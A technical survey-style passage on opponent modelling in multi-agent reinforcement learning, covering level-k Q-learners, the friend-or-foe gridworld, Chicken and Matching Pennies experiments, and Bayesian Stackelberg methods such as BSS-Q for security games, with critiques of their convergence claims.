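A learner that forecasts by counting is at level 1. An opponent may do the same to the learner, and a level-2 learner takes this into account by modelling its opponent as a level-1 learner. It keeps its own Q-table, Q₂, and an estimate of the opponent's, Q̂₁. After each step it does the following:

1. Observe both actions, a and b, both rewards, r_A and r_B, and the next state s′.
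2. Update Q̂₁(s, b, a) towards r_B plus γ times the opponent's best average value in s′. This average uses the learner's own past actions as the opponent's forecast.
3. Work out what the opponent would do in s′ according to Q̂₁, allowing for some random exploration. This is the learner's forecast.
4. Update Q₂(s, a, b) towards r_A plus γ times the learner's best average value in s′ under that forecast.

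The general-sum game from the explanation of Nash-Q shows the advantage of this. Suppose the agents play it repeatedly, with the row agent at level 2 and the column agent at level 1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Down** | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |

If the row agent has played Up in three quarters of the rounds, the column agent expects 1.25 from Left and 1.5 from Right, so it plays Right. The row agent predicts this and earns 2 with Down. Once the share of Up falls below 2/3, the column agent switches to Left, and the row agent goes back to Up and earns 3. The share of Up therefore stays near 2/3, and without exploration the row agent averages 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 2.67 per round. In the Nash equilibrium it also plays Up two thirds of the time but averages only 1.5.

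A level-3 learner models a level-2 opponent, and so on. Each level adds a Q-table, so memory and computing time grow linearly. In one set of experiments, ordinary Q-learning took 11 seconds and levels 1, 2 and 3 took 19, 26 and 35 seconds.

### Weighing several models of the opponent

A learner that doesn't know its opponent's level can run several opponent models side by side. After each round it adds 1 to the count of every model that predicted the opponent's action correctly, and it weights the models in proportion to their counts. It can also include models of opponents outside the hierarchy, such as a minimax player.

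Gallego and colleagues describe this as a Bayesian update, but it reacts more slowly than Bayes' rule normally would. If one model is always right and another is right half the time, their weights approach 2/3 and 1/3, whereas Bayes' rule would eventually give the first model almost all the weight.

The number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of opponents. A learner that believes its opponents act independently can avoid this by forecasting each one separately and multiplying the probabilities. Gallego and colleagues tested a learner against two attackers in a game where the defender divides two resources among three positions, and found that counting did better than ordinary Q-learning. But both attackers followed the same rule and always hit the same position. If each attacked every position a third of the time, separate forecasts would put a probability of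 2/3 on attacks at different positions, even though such attacks never happened.

### The friend-or-foe environment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments for studying safety problems in reinforcement learning, contains the main test. An agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the first room, a friend guesses which box the agent will choose and puts the reward there. In the second, a foe puts it in the box it considers the agent least likely to choose. In the third, the location is random. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's choice from its past choices, giving recent ones more weight. The agent should therefore stick to one box with the friend and choose unpredictably with the foe.

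Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps. A2C, which learns a stochastic policy directly, came close to the best stationary policy in all the rooms. Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, had trouble with the foe. It learned to keep walking into a wall until a random exploration move took it left or right, which worked reasonably well until the exploration rate fell towards 1%.

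Language models can do well in this environment without any training on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version that did not mention the goal, and the models averaged between 22 and 38 points out of about 40. These averages do not show whether any of the models had learned to randomise against the foe.

Gallego and colleagues kept only the foe. In their version, one box gives a reward of 50 and the other gives −50. The simplest variant has a single state, so the learner just picks a box in each of 5,000 rounds. The results were approximately as follows:

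| Learner | Reward per round |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −20 |
| Level 1, with forgetting | 0 |
| Level 2 | 40 |

The foe updates its estimate of the learner's choices by a fixed rule, which makes it predictable. Suppose it gives its old estimate a weight of 0.8 and starts at 50% for each box. If the learner chooses box 1, the estimate for that box rises to 0.6, so the foe puts the next reward in box 2. If the learner then chooses box 2, the estimate for box 1 falls to 0.48 and the reward goes back to box 1. A learner that alternates between the boxes therefore wins every time. With 10% exploration, a learner that predicted perfectly would average only 45, because half its exploratory choices would be wrong.

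The level-2 learner modeled the foe as a Q-learner, which was wrong but close enough to be useful. In this test it also was not given the foe's rewards, and assumed they were the negatives of its own. The researchers had excluded minimax-Q from their experiments for making this same zero-sum assumption. A converged minimax-Q learner would pick each box half the time and average 0 against any foe. Level 1 therefore did about as well as minimax-Q would have, and level 2 gained about 40 per round by giving up that guarantee.

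In a variant where the learner must walk to the boxes and loses 1 point per step, level 2 again earned positive rewards, and ordinary Q-learning did even worse than before. Across a range of learning rates, level 2 averaged about 41 to 49 when the initial exploration rate was 0.1 or less, but only about 15 when it was 0.5.

### Too much reasoning and too little

A higher level is not always better. When both players were at level 2, each chose the two actions equally often and averaged 0, as in the Nash equilibrium. A level-3 learner beat a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent because it expected more sophisticated play. A learner with models of both opponents put most of the weight on the correct model and exploited the level-1 opponent.

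Gallego and colleagues then used the game of Chicken, with the learner's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, −2 | −4, −4 |

Each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and both do worst if both defect. One opponent was WoLF, which changes its strategy quickly when it is losing. The other was LOQA, which Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues introduced in *LOQA* (2024). LOQA assumes that its opponent is a Q-learner and estimates the opponent's Q-values from the opponent's actions and rewards. It then adjusts its own policy to influence what the opponent will do next, which researchers call opponent shaping.

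The next table shows the learner's payoff in the outcome that each pair settled on.

| Learner | Against WoLF | Against LOQA |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Level 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Mixture of opponent models | – | −2 |

Level 2 predicted that WoLF would eventually cooperate, and defected until it did. It predicted the same of LOQA, but LOQA never cooperated, so both kept defecting. The mixture correctly predicted that LOQA would keep defecting, so it cooperated, which is the best response.

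Cooperating guarantees at least −2 in this game, and no strategy guarantees more. A foe-Q learner would therefore have done as well against LOQA as the mixture did, without modelling its opponent. Level 2 earned less than −2 against LOQA. Conceding also gives LOQA its best outcome, so a learner that reliably gives in to committed opponents makes commitment profitable. Against WoLF, however, foe-Q would have kept cooperating and missed the payoff of 1 that level 2 earned.

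In repeated Matching Pennies, the mixture matched MBOM, a deep-learning method that also combines several levels of reasoning, with both averaging about 0.45 per round against fixed strategies. The mixture did slightly better against a simple learning opponent, earning 0.42 to MBOM's 0.37. Against an opponent that reasoned about the learner, the mixture earned 0.86 and MBOM earned 0.14. The learner could predict this opponent more easily because it had a model of the opponent's reasoning.

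Other researchers have extended opponent prediction to language models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a model in a repeated negotiation simulates its opponent while deciding what to do, without further training.

### What the learner must still see

Gallego and colleagues assume that both agents see each other's actions and rewards after each round. A level-1 learner needs to see only the opponent's actions, but step 2 of the level-2 update also uses the opponent's reward. They acknowledge that security data may be incomplete, but argue that intrusion-detection logs, forensic traces, threat-intelligence feeds and after-action reports routinely show what attackers did and how much damage they caused, even if the defender could not see this at the time.

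This is a good argument for observing actions, as long as someone detects the attack. It is a weaker argument for observing rewards, because the damage to the defender is not the same as the attacker's gain.

The researchers also suggest replacing the counts with an estimate based on delayed or noisy observations, but they have not tested this. Such an estimate may be hard to make even if the opponent never changes. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that counting works well when the learner can see the whole situation in which the opponent acted. If the opponent has private information, the learner cannot tell which count to increase, and existing methods fail to model unchanging opponents accurately even in small two-player games.

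In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on a grid where each could see only nearby squares. They trained a neural network to predict where the opponent was heading, using labels made after each game from the full record of its movements. A deep Q-learner with this predictor trained reliably, while one without it failed in some runs. The advantage carried over to a new opponent that also looked for food, but in well-trained cases it disappeared against an opponent that could see everything and chased the learner.

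A forecasting defender is also predictable in security games. It picks the single action with the highest average payoff, so an attacker that knows its counts of past attacks can predict its next move. In the two-target game from the discussion of security, the defender loses 10 if the attacker hits target 1 uncovered and 4 if it hits target 2 uncovered. A level-1 defender covers target 1 when more than 2/7 of past attacks were on it, so the attacker can hit the uncovered target every time. The share of attacks on target 1 then stays close to 2/7, and the average loss is 2/7 × 10 + 5/7 × 4 = 5.71, twice the maximin loss. Exploration would change this only a little. For games like Matching Pennies, Gallego and colleagues recommend policy-based methods, which can learn mixed strategies.

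This makes the missing comparison with minimax-Q and Nash-Q important. The experiments show how much a learner can gain when one of its opponent models is roughly right, but not how much it loses, relative to a maximin strategy, against an opponent that tries to mislead it.

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) introduced Conjectural Online Learning for an attacker and a defender who are both uncertain about the computer network and each other. Each player keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the game. The true model may have a probability of 0, in which case every model the player considers is wrong. The player updates the distribution from new observations by Bayes' rule and improves its strategy by simulating play under its current model. The players' beliefs provably converge to the models that best fit the observations.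 According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), the method adapted to changes on a testbed and converged faster than current reinforcement learning methods. However, even the best available model can make poor predictions about an attack that it leaves out.

### Committing to a strategy against several types of attacker

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) combines uncertainty about the attacker with a public commitment by the defender. In the model, the attacker can be one of several types, each with its own actions and rewards. The defender knows how likely each type is in each state, and every attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy and plays a best response to it.

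Their algorithm, BSS-Q, works as follows:

1. Draw an attacker type from the known distribution for the current state.
2. Choose an action for the defender and one for that attacker, with some exploration, and let a simulator return both rewards and the next state.
3. Update the defender's Q-table for this type and the attacker's own Q-table.
4. Solve the stage game for the commitment that is best for the defender on average over all types, and store the resulting strategy and values.

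The defender learns against simulated attackers because learning against real ones would require far more encounters than it could tolerate. The simulation also supplies the attackers' rewards, but those rewards are only as accurate as the designer's assumptions.

In the two-target game, the defender's best commitment depends heavily on the type probabilities. Suppose one type values target 2 nine times as highly as target 1, and the other has the opposite preference. If the first type has a probability of 0.8, the defender should cover target 1 with probability 0.1. It then loses 0.4 on average to the first type and 9 to the second, or 2.12 overall, compared with 2.86 for the maximin strategy. If the two types are equally likely, the defender loses 4.7 with the same commitment, but would lose only 2.3 by covering target 1 with probability 0.9.

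Sengupta and Kambhampati tested BSS-Q on a web application that switches between four combinations of programming language and database to make attacks harder. The three attacker types had 269, 34 and 48 possible attacks. BSS-Q did better than random switching in every state. It also beat EXP-Q, a learner based on adversarial bandits, in two states and matched it in the others. One trial took about 151 seconds with BSS-Q and more than an hour with a Bayesian version of Nash-Q.

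Ordinary Nash-Q was fast enough for a smaller problem, placing intrusion detectors in a cloud network. It earned slightly less than BSS-Q in one of three states and about the same in the others. The researchers attribute the difference to the existence of several Nash equilibria. The only attacker type saw the defender's strategy and responded optimally, as BSS-Q assumes.

The claim that BSS-Q always converges to the best commitment is too strong. Bucarey Lopez, Ordóñez and colleagues (2019) had already shown by counterexample that some discounted Markov games have no stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning no single policy that is the defender's best commitment in every state. Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, describe such a game with two states:

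- The leader earns 1 for every round in which the follower chooses to stay where it is.
- The follower gets a small reward for moving to the other state.
- The leader can also punish the follower in a state, which costs the follower more than it gained by moving and sends it back.

The leader can keep the follower in state 1 by threatening to punish it in state 2, or keep it in state 2 by threatening to punish it in state 1. At γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 10 to the leader in state 1 and 9 in state 2. The second is worth 9 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, so neither policy is best in both states.

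Kudo and Akimoto also show that repeated backups that solve one stage game at a time, like those in BSS-Q, can settle on a poor policy when no such equilibrium exists. The convergence proof for BSS-Q has a gap similar to the one in the original Nash-Q proof. The BSS-Q proof compares two sets of Q-values as if the attacker responded to both in the same way. But if two attacks are worth 1 and 1.01 to the attacker, a tiny error in these values can change which one it prefers, and the defender's value can then jump.

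### Learning what the attackers want

More recent research studies how much a defender can learn about attackers from repeated encounters. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader that knows the payoffs of every type of follower but not how often each type occurs. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a leader that doesn't know the payoffs either. In each round the leader commits to a mixed strategy, and a follower of random type plays a best response.

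If the leader sees only the follower's action, some games are provably impossible to learn in practice. In these games, the leader earns something only if its commitment falls in one small region, and every commitment outside that region produces the same response, so the leader has to search region by region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of bits in the follower's payoffs, and with 32-bit numbers the total loss is on the order of 2⁶⁴. This is a worst case, and many games are easier, but a complete log of attacks is not always enough to find a good commitment.

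The result changes if the leader also learns the follower's type after each round. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates how common each type is, maps which commitments lead each type to which action, and discards clearly inferior commitments. It then repeats these steps with half the error tolerance. Its total loss over T rounds, compared with the best commitment, grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. A security team using it would need to identify the type of attacker behind each incident, but would not need to know in advance what that type wants. The method is practical only if the defender has few actions, because the loss can grow exponentially with the number of actions even when there is only one type of attacker.
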